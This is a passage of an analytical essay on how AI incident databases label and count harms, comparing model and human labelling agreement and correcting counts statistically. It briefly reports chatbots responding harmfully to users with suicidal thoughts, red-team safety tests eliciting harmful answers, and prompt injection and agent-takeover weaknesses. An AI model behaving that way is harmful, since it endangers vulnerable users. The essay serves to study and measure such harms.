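### Comparing the model with individual people

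Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), a team led from Arcadia Impact that includes Mylius, avoided this problem by treating the model as one more member of a panel. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* describes their tool, which searches an incident database for cases that fit a precise question. The team then uses those cases to estimate harm. For each incident, a model decides whether the subject and the harmful event each fit the question. An incident is a full match only if both fit.

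The team tested the tool on two topics, injuries involving autonomous vehicles and harmful behaviour by AI chatbots. Three people rated the vehicle cases and four rated the chatbot cases, without seeing the tool's answers. The team calculated Cohen's kappa for every pair of raters. On vehicle injuries, the average kappa for full matches was 0.69 between the model and a person and 0.56 between two people. On chatbots, the averages were 0.81 and 0.68.

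Agreement was weaker on the separate decisions behind those matches. On vehicle injuries, kappa for whether the event fitted was 0.51 between the model and people, compared with 0.80 between two people. On the subject, the model agreed with people more than they agreed with each other (0.77 against 0.67). On chatbots, agreement was lower for the subject, at 0.41 for the model and 0.51 for people. For the event, the model was close to people, at 0.83 against 0.87.

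A model and a human reviewer can agree more often on the overall answer than on its parts. Suppose the model rejects an incident because the subject is wrong, and the reviewer rejects it because the event is wrong. They disagree about both parts and still agree that the incident is not a match. The disagreement may not matter to an analyst who only wants a list of matches, but it matters more to someone who relies on the model's reasons or wants to reuse one part of the answer for another question.

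Mengesha and colleagues call their test a "sanity-check" and warn that it has "negligible statistical power". Each topic had only three to six human-human pairs and three or four model-human pairs. In one chatbot pair, the model and the person agreed perfectly on full matches, which made the team suspect that the rater had seen the model's labels. If the average of 0.81 includes that pair, the other three average about 0.75. The team ran one model once, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was already old. For a proper test, it recommends a second model, a second run and at least five raters per topic.

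Popchanovska and colleagues also compared their model, GPT-5-mini, with individual people, on a much larger sample. Because each record could have several labels, they used the Jaccard index, which is the number of labels two raters both chose divided by the number that at least one of them chose. The Jaccard index was 0.66 between the two annotators, and 0.76 and 0.81 between the model and each of them. Cohen's kappa was also lower between the annotators (0.76) than between the model and each of them (0.84 and 0.88).

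This is the best result for a model in any of these studies. If the errors were independent, it would mean the model was more accurate than the annotators. But there are good reasons to think that the model and the annotators shared some errors.

First, Popchanovska and colleagues wrote definitions for their categories and rules for telling similar ones apart, but they didn't give these to the model or the annotators, who all worked from the category names alone. All three raters might interpret the name "Usage & Access Limitations" the same way, and their interpretation could still differ from the paper's definition. As the team acknowledges, the test measures how consistently people and the model interpret the names, but not how closely the labels follow the definitions.

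The annotators also never saw the news articles. They read a list of actions that the model had extracted from each article, so if the model had left out a lawsuit, all three raters would have missed it. Popchanovska and colleagues checked the extraction separately by having another model, Claude Opus 5.5, compare 375 extracted statements with the articles. It judged 86.7% of the statements faithful. Most of the faulty ones had dropped a hedge or an attribution, and the errors were concentrated in articles not written in English.

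The conflict-of-interest label shows that high agreement with one annotator doesn't establish that a label is correct. The model applied it to six records, and the second annotator had applied it to all six. The model's kappa was 0.85 with the second annotator but only 0.21 with the first. The model and the second annotator may both have understood the category correctly, or they may both have read too much into its name, and the kappas would be the same either way.

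### Balanced samples and pre-filled labels

Human coders agreed with each other more often than with GPT-4 Turbo in *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025), which used the model to record what happened after 1,060 incidents, such as whether anyone apologised, paid compensation or changed the law. The coders agreed with each other on 93% of decisions about which actions had occurred and 90% of decisions about who had taken them. The model matched the human labels 87% and 79% of the time, respectively.

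These are raw percentages, but one of them can be corrected for chance. For each of ten kinds of action, Xiao and colleagues tested the model on 20 incidents, ten with the action and ten without. Chance agreement on such a sample is 50%, so 87% corresponds to a kappa of 0.74.

The human figures are less certain, because each pair of coders had only five cases in common. The results for separate kinds of action are also uncertain. The model got 19 of 20 right for lawsuits (Wilson interval 76% to 99%) and 16 of 20 for compensation (58% to 92%), which is too few cases to establish a clear difference.

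Balancing the sample made sense because only 6% of the incidents involved compensation, so a random sample of 20 would probably have included only one or two of them. But accuracy on a balanced sample doesn't carry over to the full collection, where many more incidents without compensation could be mislabeled as involving it.

The largest of these projects is RiskNet (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of AI incidents drawn mainly from English and Chinese news. A language model filled in preliminary labels for 2,285 incidents. Two experts then reviewed each incident independently, starting from the model's labels, and a third settled the disagreements. The experts' kappa was 0.74, much higher than the MIT reviewers' 0.31 and 0.56.

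Both RiskNet experts saw the same suggested answer before giving their own, so we can't conclude that they were better or that their instructions were clearer. If both left the suggestion unchanged, they agreed, whether they had checked it carefully or were getting tired. Two experts who accepted every suggestion would have a kappa of 1. Pre-filled labels save a lot of work and may well improve the final dataset, but they make agreement between reviewers much less informative.

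Zhang and colleagues then tested five setups, some with models they had trained on the expert labels and some with prompts alone. Accuracy was only 50% to 54% on EU risk level, but 91% to 94% on whether the cause arose before or after deployment. Almost every incident happens after deployment, so a model can score well on the timing question by nearly always giving that answer. Four of the five setups had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of only 0.32 to 0.34 on this question, as one might expect from a model that did so. The MIT pilot has a similar weakness because its causal taxonomy includes the same timing question, which the pilot scored by exact match with no correction for chance.

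Zhang and colleagues also measured how many relevant articles the model missed, which the other studies mostly did not do. People labelled 2,000 articles about AI, of which 193 described a specific incident. The model found 147 of these and missed 46, a recall of 76%. Its precision was 90%.

| Study | Items labelled by people | Target for the model | Agreement between people | Model's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
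| MIT AI Risk Initiative | 10 incidents | Consensus of two reviewers | Weighted kappa of 0.31 (severity) and 0.56 (EU risk level) | Several models above baseline on severity; four of eight below zero on EU risk level |
| Mengesha and colleagues | Samples on two topics | Individual raters | Kappa of 0.56 and 0.68 | Kappa of 0.69 and 0.81 |
| Popchanovska and colleagues | 300 records | Each of two annotators | Kappa of 0.76 | Kappa of 0.84 and 0.88 |
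| Xiao and colleagues | 200 cases, half with the action | Human labels | 93% on actions | 87% on actions |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2,285 incidents with pre-filled labels | Experts' corrected labels | Kappa of 0.74 | 50% to 54% on EU risk level |

### When the categories are vague

Some evidence supports the builders' reply that the categories, and not the model, may be at fault when experts disagree. The disagreements that Mylius found were concentrated in the kinds of harm that depend most on interpretation. An early experiment with GPT-4 also suggests that one shouldn't treat human labels as the truth. Chen, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Incidents Classification*, asked two experts to score labels from 1 to 10 without knowing whether a person or the model had produced them. The model's labels averaged 7.73 and the human ones 7.17. The experts marked the human labels down for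 plain mistakes (typing errors and wrong locations) as well as for a lack of consensus about the type of harm. The study covered only 17 incidents, and the experts' scores varied more for the model's labels than for the human ones, so the difference in averages may mean very little.

Vagueness doesn't explain the results for EU risk level. The MIT reviewers, using the same instructions as the models, agreed more on that taxonomy than on severity, yet four of the models still did worse than chance. The MIT AI Risk Initiative thinks the models had trouble telling the definitions of the levels apart. One reason may be that the AI Act mostly sorts systems by what people use them for, not by how much damage they have done, so a devastating scam can involve a tool that isn't classed as high-risk.

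The reply is more convincing for severity, but when experts agree less, the baseline is lower and easier for a model to reach. Beating 0.31 on a vague scale is therefore a small achievement. It also does not help a policymaker find out whether severe incidents are becoming more common, because two competent people could read the same reports and draw different charts.

Researchers can test whether a taxonomy's definitions are causing disagreement by writing clearer ones, giving them to new reviewers and checking whether agreement improves on incidents that nobody has discussed yet. If it does, the original wording was the problem. If it doesn't, the reports may contain too little information, or the category may be a matter of opinion. In that case, it would be more honest to publish the range of expert answers than a single consensus label. The Initiative is considering a related change,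 in which the model would score how relevant each domain is to an incident instead of choosing one.

Some labels can be checked against sources outside the article. Court records show whether a judge imposed a fine, and a company's registration shows where it is based. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 gave the city of one company's headquarters as "Silicon Valley", which is a region. Checking a sample of labels against such records would test correctness directly. The MIT reviewers had to rely on the reports alone, which is a sensible rule for testing whether a model reads as a person does. But if a newspaper wrongly blamed AI for a forged photograph, the reviewers and the model would all record an AI incident and so agree on a wrong label.

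## How labelling errors change counts of AI incidents

Even if a model labelled every news story correctly, counting its labels could give a badly wrong number of incidents. Mengesha and colleagues had this problem when they searched the OECD monitor for American cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. A language model found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the team removed duplicates and general reports, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

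Most of the entries they removed were about the right subject but didn't describe new events, so a more accurate model would probably have kept them too. Anyone who uses a chart of AI incidents therefore needs to know how the monitor turns articles into entries, as well as how often it picks the wrong label.

### From articles to entries

The monitor receives events that Event Registry has tagged with concepts such as machine learning, generative AI, self-driving cars or facial recognition. A story about a faulty benefits formula may never reach the monitor if reporters don't describe the formula as AI. The size of the feed is also unclear. The OECD's current methodology puts it at more than 150,000 articles a day, while an earlier OECD post described 150,000 sources and over a million stories a day. If the feed has changed size, the number of incidents recorded has probably changed too.

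OpenAI's GPT-4o mini filters the events, and the larger GPT-4o labels those that remain. In the first round, the models are given only Event Registry's summary of each event. In the second, they are given the articles. GPT-4o therefore has several chances to catch a false alarm, but no later step restores an event that GPT-4o mini wrongly discarded. If each model kept 90% of the real incidents it processed, the first round would lose 19% of real incidents.

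Labelling an event by majority vote across articles helps if the articles are independent accounts, but newspapers often reprint the same agency story. If five articles reprinted a mistaken report, the event would get the wrong label even if two more careful articles had it right.

A third OpenAI model, o3-mini, writes the rest of the record when the entry first appears. It uses three articles from different outlets, which the system picks by how highly each outlet ranks in its own country. The OECD doesn't describe any later update, so if the first reports blame an AI system and an investigation clears it a month later, the original details may well remain.

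Finally, the system checks whether the event is already in the monitor. Software converts each summary into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts about similar subjects get similar lists. It then compares the new summary (a) with each existing one (b) using cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

A result close to 1 means the two lists point in almost the same direction, which usually indicates similar subjects. The system uses o3-mini to check whether the new event belongs with any of the ten closest entries.

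Summaries of different events may be nearly identical, as when two families sue the same chatbot company, and merging them would lose an incident. The first report of a death may also look quite different from a report of the court ruling a year later, even though both concern the same person. o3-mini compares each new summary with only the ten closest entries, and the right one may not be among them when the monitor already holds dozens of similar entries, as it did for chatbots and self-harm in 2025.

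The system also collects articles for only four days after an event. The OECD says later articles "are likely to be misclassified as a separate event". Mengesha and colleagues point out that coverage often continues for months or years, as initial reports give way to analysis and trend stories. One death could therefore produce an entry when it happens, another when the family sues and a third when the company settles.

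### Ten entries a day or thirty

The OECD has given two figures for the monitor's daily output, about 10 entries and about 30, and probably wrote them at different times. The AI Index's average works out at about 11 a day, while more recent totals fit the higher figure. The monitor held about 14,192 entries in early April 2026, 18,935 around 10 November according to OECD figures, and 19,660 by 5 December. It therefore grew by about 21 entries a day up to November and 29 a day after that.

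More AI news, more duplicates or the OECD's relabelling of its records from before November 2024 could have nearly tripled the count without a similar rise in AI harm. If the OECD is also recovering old events that the previous method missed, some of the 29 a day are not recent.

The OECD's wording suggests, however, that it is relabelling only the incidents and hazards it had already collected. In that case, the new models can remove false alarms from the early years but can't add anything the old method missed. The finished series would undercount the early years and exaggerate the rise since then. The OECD could help settle the question by publishing the date it added each entry to the monitor alongside the date of the event.

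The old method classified single sentences, using a classifier built on RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019. For example, it judged whether a sentence about a Tesla on Autopilot hitting a parked car described an AI incident involving Tesla and Autopilot. The OECD's definition of an incident was also looser at the time, because it included "deviations from expected performance" that might have harmed nobody.

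In tests, the old classifier had 89% precision and 90% recall. These scores are less impressive than they look because 245 of the 339 test examples were real incidents, compared with about one in a hundred events in the live feed. The scores imply that the classifier wrongly flagged about 27 of the other 94 examples. At that rate, it would wrongly flag nearly 290 of the 990 or so irrelevant events in a day's news. The true number was probably much lower, because the developers had deliberately chosen negative examples that resembled incidents, but we can't tell from the test how much lower.

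The old method did worse on the type of harm, with precision and recall of 57%. It also allowed just one type per incident, whereas the current models can choose several. For example, an entry from April 2026 about a sexualised deepfake in a German state parliament counts as psychological harm, reputational harm and a violation of rights. Until the OECD finishes relabelling, a chart of any one type of harm could show a jump in late 2024 simply because an entry can now count in several categories.

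### Incidents in which AI prevented the harm

Some of the current labels are wrong. In early April 2026, the 16 newest entries on the page of the OECD's incident monitor, *AIM*, included one about an 18-year-old in Raebareli, India, who had posted about suicide on Instagram. Meta's alert system detected the post and notified the police, who reached the teenager within 12 minutes. The entry is labelled "AI incident", and the model's printed reason is that the system "directly led to preventing injury or death".

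The same list has an entry about a South Korean government system that finds sexual exploitation material online and requests its deletion. The model labelled this an incident too, again because the AI helped to prevent harm. It labelled a third entry, about military drones in Ukraine, a hazard on the stated grounds that "no harm has yet occurred", although the summary reports civilian casualties.

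That makes three clear mistakes in 16 entries. If the 16 were a random sample, the Wilson interval for the error rate would run from about 7% to 43%. But they all come from the same few days, so even that wide range is only a rough guide.

The two rescue entries have the label "AI incident" but no type of harm, which is a contradiction under the OECD's definition. A simple rule could automatically send every such entry to a person for review. The rule would miss the drone entry, because entries for hazards also list the harms that might occur.

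Other entries are matters of judgement. In one, security researchers found that excessive default permissions in Google's Vertex AI could let attackers take over AI agents. The model labelled this an incident, but the summary mentions no victim, so "hazard" seems a better fit. In another, Singapore's regulator had warned X and TikTok about harmful content, and the model inferred that AI was involved from a guess that the platforms' moderation systems "likely rely on AI".

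The OECD entry *Waymo Self-Driving Car Kills Beloved San Francisco Bodega Cat* (2025) describes the death of KitKat, a cat that lived at a neighbourhood market. The model labelled the death an incident, though it also recorded that the harm was to an animal. The OECD's definition covers injury to people and harm to property, communities or the environment, so the death could arguably count as harm to property or perhaps to a community. An official counting injuries to people caused by self-driving cars would still want to exclude it.

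The effect of a wrong label depends on what someone is counting. Labelling the drone casualties as a hazard lowers the number of incidents by one but does not change the combined count of incidents and hazards. Labelling the two rescues as incidents raises both counts.

Combined counts are also weak because they include many hazards. When Mengesha and colleagues were writing, the monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, so more than a third of the entries were about harm that had not happened. One hazard in the April list is a Chinese company's permission to test driverless taxis in Hangzhou. A combined count can therefore rise because companies are announcing more products.

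GPT-4o and o3-mini are old by late-2026 standards, and a newer model might well avoid labelling a rescue as an incident. It would help less with duplicates and reports that cover many events.

### How 77 matches became three cases

A composite report is a news story or statement about a pattern of harm rather than a single event. The April list contains several, including one about a surge in attacks on software interfaces across the Asia-Pacific region and one about the growing number of fake legal precedents in South Korean courts. In October, the OECD added an entry about court records showing that TikTok employees had repeatedly warned executives about harm to children. In November, it added one about a general warning from Greek officials that attackers were using AI against power, water and health systems.

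There is no single correct way to count composite reports, which cover many events. The April list also has one entry for the millions of sexually explicit deepfakes generated by Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. That entry adds one to the total, the same as the entry for a retouched campaign photograph of a local politician in Rotterdam. Leaving composite reports out would lose evidence of widespread harm, but counting each as a single event makes the total hard to interpret.

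The chatbot study shows how much this can matter. The OECD doesn't offer a bulk download, so Mengesha and colleagues used the website's option to save up to 100 results at a time and combined the files. They kept entries from the United States that involved chatbots or content generation and listed death, physical injury or psychological harm. A language model then compared the entries with the team's question. (The paper isn't entirely clear about which model did this. It attributes the matches to "LLM analysis" but also says that its purpose-built tool ran only on the AI Incident Database.)

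Most of the 85 matches for 2024 and 2025 were about actual self-harm, the lawsuits that followed or the general tendency of chatbots to respond badly. After removing composite reports and duplicates, the team was left with one suicide in 2024 and three cases in 2025. It counted four harms in the three 2025 cases, probably because one was a murder-suicide.

Matches rose almost tenfold from 2024 to 2025, but separate cases only tripled. If duplicates and composite reports had inflated both years equally, the totals would have been wrong but the trend would have been accurate. Instead, matches per case rose from 8 in 2024 to about 26 in 2025. Longer coverage of the same lawsuits could explain this rise, especially with a four-day limit on collecting articles.

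Even the tripling is weak evidence that the underlying rate rose. If the rate had been the same in both years, each of the four cases would have been equally likely to fall in either year, and the chance of three or more falling in 2025 would have been 5 in 16, or 31%.

The AI Incident Database has far fewer entries than the OECD monitor. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports 148 new incident numbers from May to July 2026, or about 1.6 a day. Yet the team found more separate cases of the kind it wanted in the AI Incident Database, whose 12 matches for 2025 included six individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts. The OECD monitor's 77 matches included three. The searches differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a larger database doesn't necessarily cover more events.

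The AI Incident Database still contained composite reports, though, despite human editing. The other six matches were three safety tests, in which researchers got chatbots to give harmful answers, and three composite reports. The first composite report was a warning from the American Psychological Association about chatbots on Character.AI, a platform where users talk to invented characters. The second was OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking. The third was an assessment of chatbot personas, found on several platforms, that appeared to promote suicide and other harms.

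To account for entries that describe many harms, the team's tool gives each entry a range for the number of harms and adds up the ranges. The total for 2024 was two, both suicides. The total for 2025 was between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of the increase came from the OpenAI statement and the assessment of personas.

Part of this may come from misreading what the OpenAI number measures. People who show signs of suicidal thinking are at risk if a chatbot responds badly, but the number doesn't mean that it responded badly to all of them. The range is also too low as an estimate of the people at risk. OpenAI's figure was 0.15% of weekly active users. ChatGPT had about 850 million weekly users by December 2025, roughly 18% of them in the United States, which gives about 230,000 Americans in a single week.

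The tool had agreed well with human raters about which incidents matched a question, but that test did not cover how many harms each match contained. A better model might correctly classify OpenAI's statement as describing people at risk. People would still have to choose a rule for comparing one person's death with a statement about hundreds of thousands of conversations.

### Separating harm from use

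Suppose that every entry described exactly one real event. The number of entries would still depend on three things that Mengesha and colleagues want to keep apart: how much people use a system, how often it causes harm when they use it, and how likely someone is to report that harm. In simplified form:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per exposure × share of harm reported

Exposure here means the number of opportunities for harm. If chatbot use triples and nothing else changes, recorded incidents triple, although each conversation is as safe as before. Recorded incidents also triple if use stays the same but newspapers become three times as likely to report a case.

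The team's method borrows from epidemiology. It starts with a question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event counts as harm, and over what period. For chatbots, the team looked at conversations in which US users sought support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. It asked in how many of these conversations each year the chatbot encouraged the user or failed to discourage them.

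Nobody publishes that number, so the team estimated it. It first combined figures on ChatGPT's users, share of web traffic and share of users in the United States. From these, it estimated that weekly US users of all chatbots rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. The team then applied OpenAI's 0.15% to every chatbot and every week, which gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

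To estimate how many conversations were harmful, the team used OpenAI's published comparison of how its models respond to difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. From this, it estimated that about 60% of responses were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. It then multiplied each month's conversations by that month's rate, which gave about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

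| Measure for the United States | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Harmful responses per 100 such conversations | 60 | 33 | Down 44% |
| Matches in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | 9.6 times as many |
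| Separate cases among those matches | 1 | 3 | 3 times as many |

So harm per conversation fell while total harm rose. Mengesha and colleagues call this pattern "mitigating", meaning exposure grows but each use becomes less harmful. Their other categories are "escalating", where exposure and harm per use both grow; "concentrating", where fewer people face greater harm; and "receding", where neither exposure nor harm per use grows.

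The team is only moderately confident in the result. It assumed that the true harm in each year could be anywhere from half to double its estimate, and that the exposure figures could be off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. Random draws from those ranges gave "mitigating" 59% of the time, "escalating" 10% of the time and no clear answer the rest of the time.

The estimate also depends heavily on figures from OpenAI, which has an interest in showing that its models are improving. The 0.15% figure affects the totals, but dividing harm by exposure cancels it out, so the finding that each conversation became safer comes almost entirely from the company's own response rates. Those rates describe difficult conversations, so 60% may be much too high for ordinary ones, in which case the totals are also too high.

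The finding that harm per conversation fell holds up fairly well even if other companies' chatbots didn't improve, provided that OpenAI's rates are roughly right. The fall would just be smaller. By late 2025, OpenAI's share of use had fallen to about 60%. If the other 40% of conversations had gone badly 60% of the time throughout 2025, the overall rate for the year would be about 44%, and the total would be 5.3 million instead of 4 million.

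The incident databases contributed almost nothing to these estimates. The team used recorded incidents as a minimum for the true amount of harm, and a minimum of four cases, or even 110,025, barely constrains an estimate of 4 million. Most of the 4 million are bad answers that may have had no further consequences. The databases were more useful for understanding what went wrong in particular cases.

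### What shares of coverage measure

The OECD's own analysts take a different approach in *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, comparing 14 themes by their share of coverage. They describe three patterns: some themes take up a growing share, some come and go, and some are declining. They are careful to say that some risks are "gaining visibility relative to others", which is a claim about media attention and not about the amount of harm.

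A theme's share of the total, unlike its raw count, stays the same if the news feed doubles in size and every theme doubles with it. But duplicates distort the shares unless every theme has the same proportion of them. A theme with many long-running lawsuits will probably have a higher proportion of duplicates than one with brief local scams, so its share will be too large.

A problem can also grow while its share of entries falls. If a theme goes from 100 of 1,000 entries to 150 of 2,000, its number of entries rises by 50% but its share drops from 10% to 7.5%.

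The same applies to the OECD's remark that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Judging whether AI systems are becoming more dangerous to use requires knowing how much people use them, and the number of AI stories is a poor substitute. More stories about share prices and product launches would lower the share of incidents without making anyone safer.

### Is an inflated count still a lower bound?

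Mengesha and colleagues defend using the OECD monitor, though they know better than most how many duplicates it contains. They argue that most harm from AI never reaches a database, so even one that overcounts some incidents is likely to be "a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm".

Before an incident can appear in a database, someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, make a record and report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the incident has to fit its definition. If half of the incidents that reached each of these six steps passed it, only about 1.6% would be counted. Slow or scattered harms are especially likely to be missed, such as those from a credit-scoring system that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few reporters write in English.

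Whether the lower bound holds depends on how underreporting compares with duplication. If a database records a share r of all incidents and has d entries for each one, then:

entries = d × r × true number of incidents

The number of entries is a lower bound on the number of real cases only if d × r is no more than 1. In the chatbot example for 2025, there were about 26 matches per separate case, so the 77 matches would be a lower bound only if the monitor had picked up no more than about 4% of the real cases.

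If a case means any conversation in which a chatbot responded harmfully, the estimate is 4 million, so a lower bound of 77 is correct but useless. If a case means a person who was physically harmed, nobody knows whether there were 77 in the United States that year. There may well have been more, but the monitor's duplicates don't prove it.

The defence is weakest for the harms that get the most attention. Mengesha and colleagues list fatal self-driving car crashes investigated by a regulator among the incidents most likely to reach a database. A database may include nearly all of these crashes, and each may attract months of coverage. If r is close to 1, even two entries per crash would put the count well above the true number.

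Lower bounds can't establish a trend. Suppose a database correctly records at least 8 cases in one year and at least 77 in the next. The true counts could be 1,000 and 500, a fall of half. People often want these databases to show trends. Mengesha and colleagues consulted 42 professionals who work on AI risk and found a consistent need to know which harms are increasing.

The team responds that stable biases cancel out in a comparison of two periods. If a database misses 95% of cases every year, its total still rises and falls with the real number. The argument is sensible, but it requires the measurement method to stay the same. The OECD changed its method in November 2024, near the end of the first of the two years in the chatbot study, and the number of matches per case then more than tripled. A constant rate of false positives would distort a trend more predictably, and statisticians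 can sometimes correct for that.

These problems also affect the content-generation chart in the *International AI Safety Report*, which covers both deepfake pornography and scams. Mengesha and colleagues think that non-consensual sexual deepfakes are now too common for incident reports to measure, and that surveys and platform data would work better. They applied their own method to deepfake scams and concluded that the trend was unclassifiable. Scammers don't announce their attempts, and most failed attempts go unreported.

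## Correcting statistics for known labelling errors

A count can still be useful when the model behind it makes mistakes, if someone has measured how often it makes them. AI incidents are a hard case because they are rare in the news, so a small mistake in the measured error rate can change the corrected count a lot. Methods that use a random sample of human labels are safer, but people have to read more than they would for a ten-incident pilot. Correcting labels also doesn't remove duplicates or composite reports, unless the people who make the gold set mark whether each entry describes one new event.

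### The standard correction

The usual formula requires recall and specificity, which is the share of irrelevant items that the model correctly rejects. If the model rejects 980 of 1,000 irrelevant events, its specificity is 98%.

The events that a model flags are a mixture of real incidents it caught and irrelevant events it failed to reject:

observed share = recall × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

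Collecting the terms that contain the true share gives:

observed share = (recall + specificity − 1) × true share + (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives the correction:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists use the Rogan-Gladen formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains that the formula fails when recall equals 1 − specificity, because the denominator is then zero. A model with these error rates flags real and irrelevant events at the same rate, so its flags can't be used to estimate how many events are real.

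Suppose 1,000 news events arrive and 10 are real incidents. A model with a recall of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.98 flags, on average, 9.5 of the real incidents and 19.8 of the other 990 events. That makes about 29 flags, of which about a third are real. Now suppose coverage of AI doubles to 2,000 events, still with 10 real incidents. The model flags about 49 events, so a chart of its output would show a 68% increase even though the number of real incidents had not changed.

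The correction gives the right share for both periods. In the first, the observed share is 0.0293, so the corrected share is (0.0293 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01, or 10 events in 1,000. In the second, the observed share is 0.02465 and the corrected share is 0.005, or 10 events in 2,000.

The correction works so neatly because the example assumes we know the specificity exactly. If an analyst thought it was 0.985 instead of 0.98, the corrected counts would be about 15 for the first period and about 21 for the second, so the chart would still show a false rise of 35%. If the analyst thought it was 0.97, the first count would be slightly below zero. In a real audit of AI recommendation systems, *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the specificity for one catalogue was estimated from only three human labels, and three of the four corrected values were negative.

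The estimate depends much less on recall than on specificity. Using a recall of 0.85 instead of 0.95 would change the estimate from 10 to 11. People would have to label about 3,000 irrelevant events to measure specificity to within half a percentage point, and even then the estimate could be anywhere from about 5 to 15.

There is a cheaper way to deal with false alarms, which is to read the flagged events:

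true number = flagged events × precision / recall

Reading 29 events doesn't take long and shows directly how many are real, but someone still has to sample the rejected events to estimate recall. Precision goes out of date quickly. When coverage doubles in the example, precision falls from 32% to 19%, although the model hasn't changed. An analyst who reused the old precision would estimate 17 incidents instead of 10.

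The correction cannot give a reliable estimate when a model misses most of the cases it is meant to find. *Catching One in Five* (2026) applied it to an AI judge that found only about a fifth of the faults in customer-service transactions. If such a judge flags 10% of cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 29% to 56%. In one part of the study the judge flagged no cases, so there was nothing to correct.

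### What the OWASP analysis corrected

Lambros and Wilson tried to correct a collection of AI incidents category by category. Their snapshot contained 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had usable labels. Of these, 6,297 came from public databases of software vulnerabilities and 342 came from AIAAIC, a database of AI harms and controversies whose entries read like news summaries.

Three models, Qwen 235B, Llama 405B and DeepSeek V3, independently sorted each incident into one of 20 categories or marked it as out of scope. A single reviewer, the project's author, then labelled 1,200 incidents as a gold set. The reviewer first labelled each incident from the text alone, then looked at the models' votes and made a final decision.

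The blind labels disagreed with the models' consensus 75% of the time, while the final labels disagreed with it in 553 of the 1,200 cases, or 46%. So after seeing the models' answer, the reviewer moved towards it in many cases. The models' output may have alerted the reviewer to things they had missed, or the reviewer may have deferred to it too easily. With only one reviewer, there is no way to tell. Lambros and Wilson call this the central limitation of their study, and published all three sets of labels so that others can check.

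The team estimated precision from the gold set and another 323 manual checks. Precision ranged from 93% for prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into the text a model reads, to 13% for weaknesses in vector databases, which many AI applications use for search. Four categories were below 50%. One of these had a single precision check, so its estimate of 33% had an interval of 3% to 78%.

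Lambros and Wilson put these error rates into a Bayesian model. It starts with a range of plausible values for each category's precision, recall and true rate of incidents, then uses the data to narrow the ranges. It produces 16,000 plausible sets of true rates, each of which gives a ranking of the categories. This has a big advantage over putting a single value for each error rate into a formula, because the rankings reflect uncertainty about the error rates. For many categories, the 90% interval for rank spanned ten or more of the 20 positions.

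The paper is inconsistent about the direction of its corrections. In one passage, categories with low precision get "large upward corrections" because much of their count is noise. In a later one, the correction for categories above 50% precision is a "moderate downward nudge". The later passage has the direction right, because low precision makes the raw count too high and the correction should lower it. An upward correction is appropriate for low recall, which makes the raw count too low.

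False positives and missed cases can cancel out. If a model puts 100 incidents in a category with 13% precision, 13 of them belong there. If its recall is also 13%, those 13 are 13% of the real cases, so there are 100 real cases and the raw count is correct by accident. A category with low precision needs an upward correction only if its recall is even lower.

That may be what happened with the 342 journalistic incidents, where the team had very little to go on because all 323 manual checks were on the software vulnerabilities. For the journalistic incidents, the Bayesian model began by treating every precision from 0% to 100% as equally likely. For recall, which the team couldn't measure directly in 16 of the 20 categories, it assumed an average of about 1%. At their averages of 50% precision and 1% recall, these assumptions would turn 100 labelled incidents into 5,000 real ones. The model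 uses the full ranges, so it doesn't just multiply by 50, but the assumptions clearly have a large effect on the results. The effect is largest for harms such as deepfakes and misinformation, which news-based incident databases also try to count.

The ranking of risks in the corrected incident data agreed only weakly with a vote by about 29 practitioners on which risks are most important. The weighted kappa was 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the agreement could be no better than chance. Misinformation ranked second in the incident data and thirteenth in the vote, while prompt injection ranked twelfth in the incident data and first in the vote.

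A low kappa here doesn't show that the labels were wrong, because practitioners may reasonably worry about an attack that defences usually stop, or one too new to have produced many reports. Some of the misinformation incidents could equally have been labelled "weaponised" use of AI, and correcting for precision can't determine where the boundary between those categories should be.

The team also checked whether other models would have changed the ranking. Four models relabelled the evaluation set, and none clearly improved on the original order, which had a correlation of 0.918 with the order in the gold set. This is reassuring, but all four models are old by late-2026 standards, and the test relied on the same reviewer's labels. The original classifier also never used the "out of scope" option, although about 38% of the gold set belonged there. (Elsewhere the paper reports that the models'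 consensus put 2,394 incidents out of scope, so it seems to describe two different sets of labels.)

### Combining model labels with a random human sample

Another approach doesn't require separate estimates of recall and specificity. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, measure how far the model's mistakes shift the final figure and subtract the difference. People label a random sample, and the model labels both that sample and everything else. For a share or an average, the estimate is:

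estimate = average model label on the other items − average of (model label − human label) in the sample

Suppose a model labels 30% of 10,000 incident reports as severe. In a random sample of 500 other reports, it labels 155 as severe (31%), while people label 120 as severe (24%). The model overcounts by 7 percentage points in the sample, so the corrected estimate for the 10,000 reports is 23%.

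If the model made 45 false alarms and missed 10 severe cases in the sample, the 95% interval for the combined estimate would be 3.0 points either way, compared with 3.7 points for the 500 human labels alone. Without the model, people would have to label about 790 reports to get an equally narrow interval, nearly 300 more.

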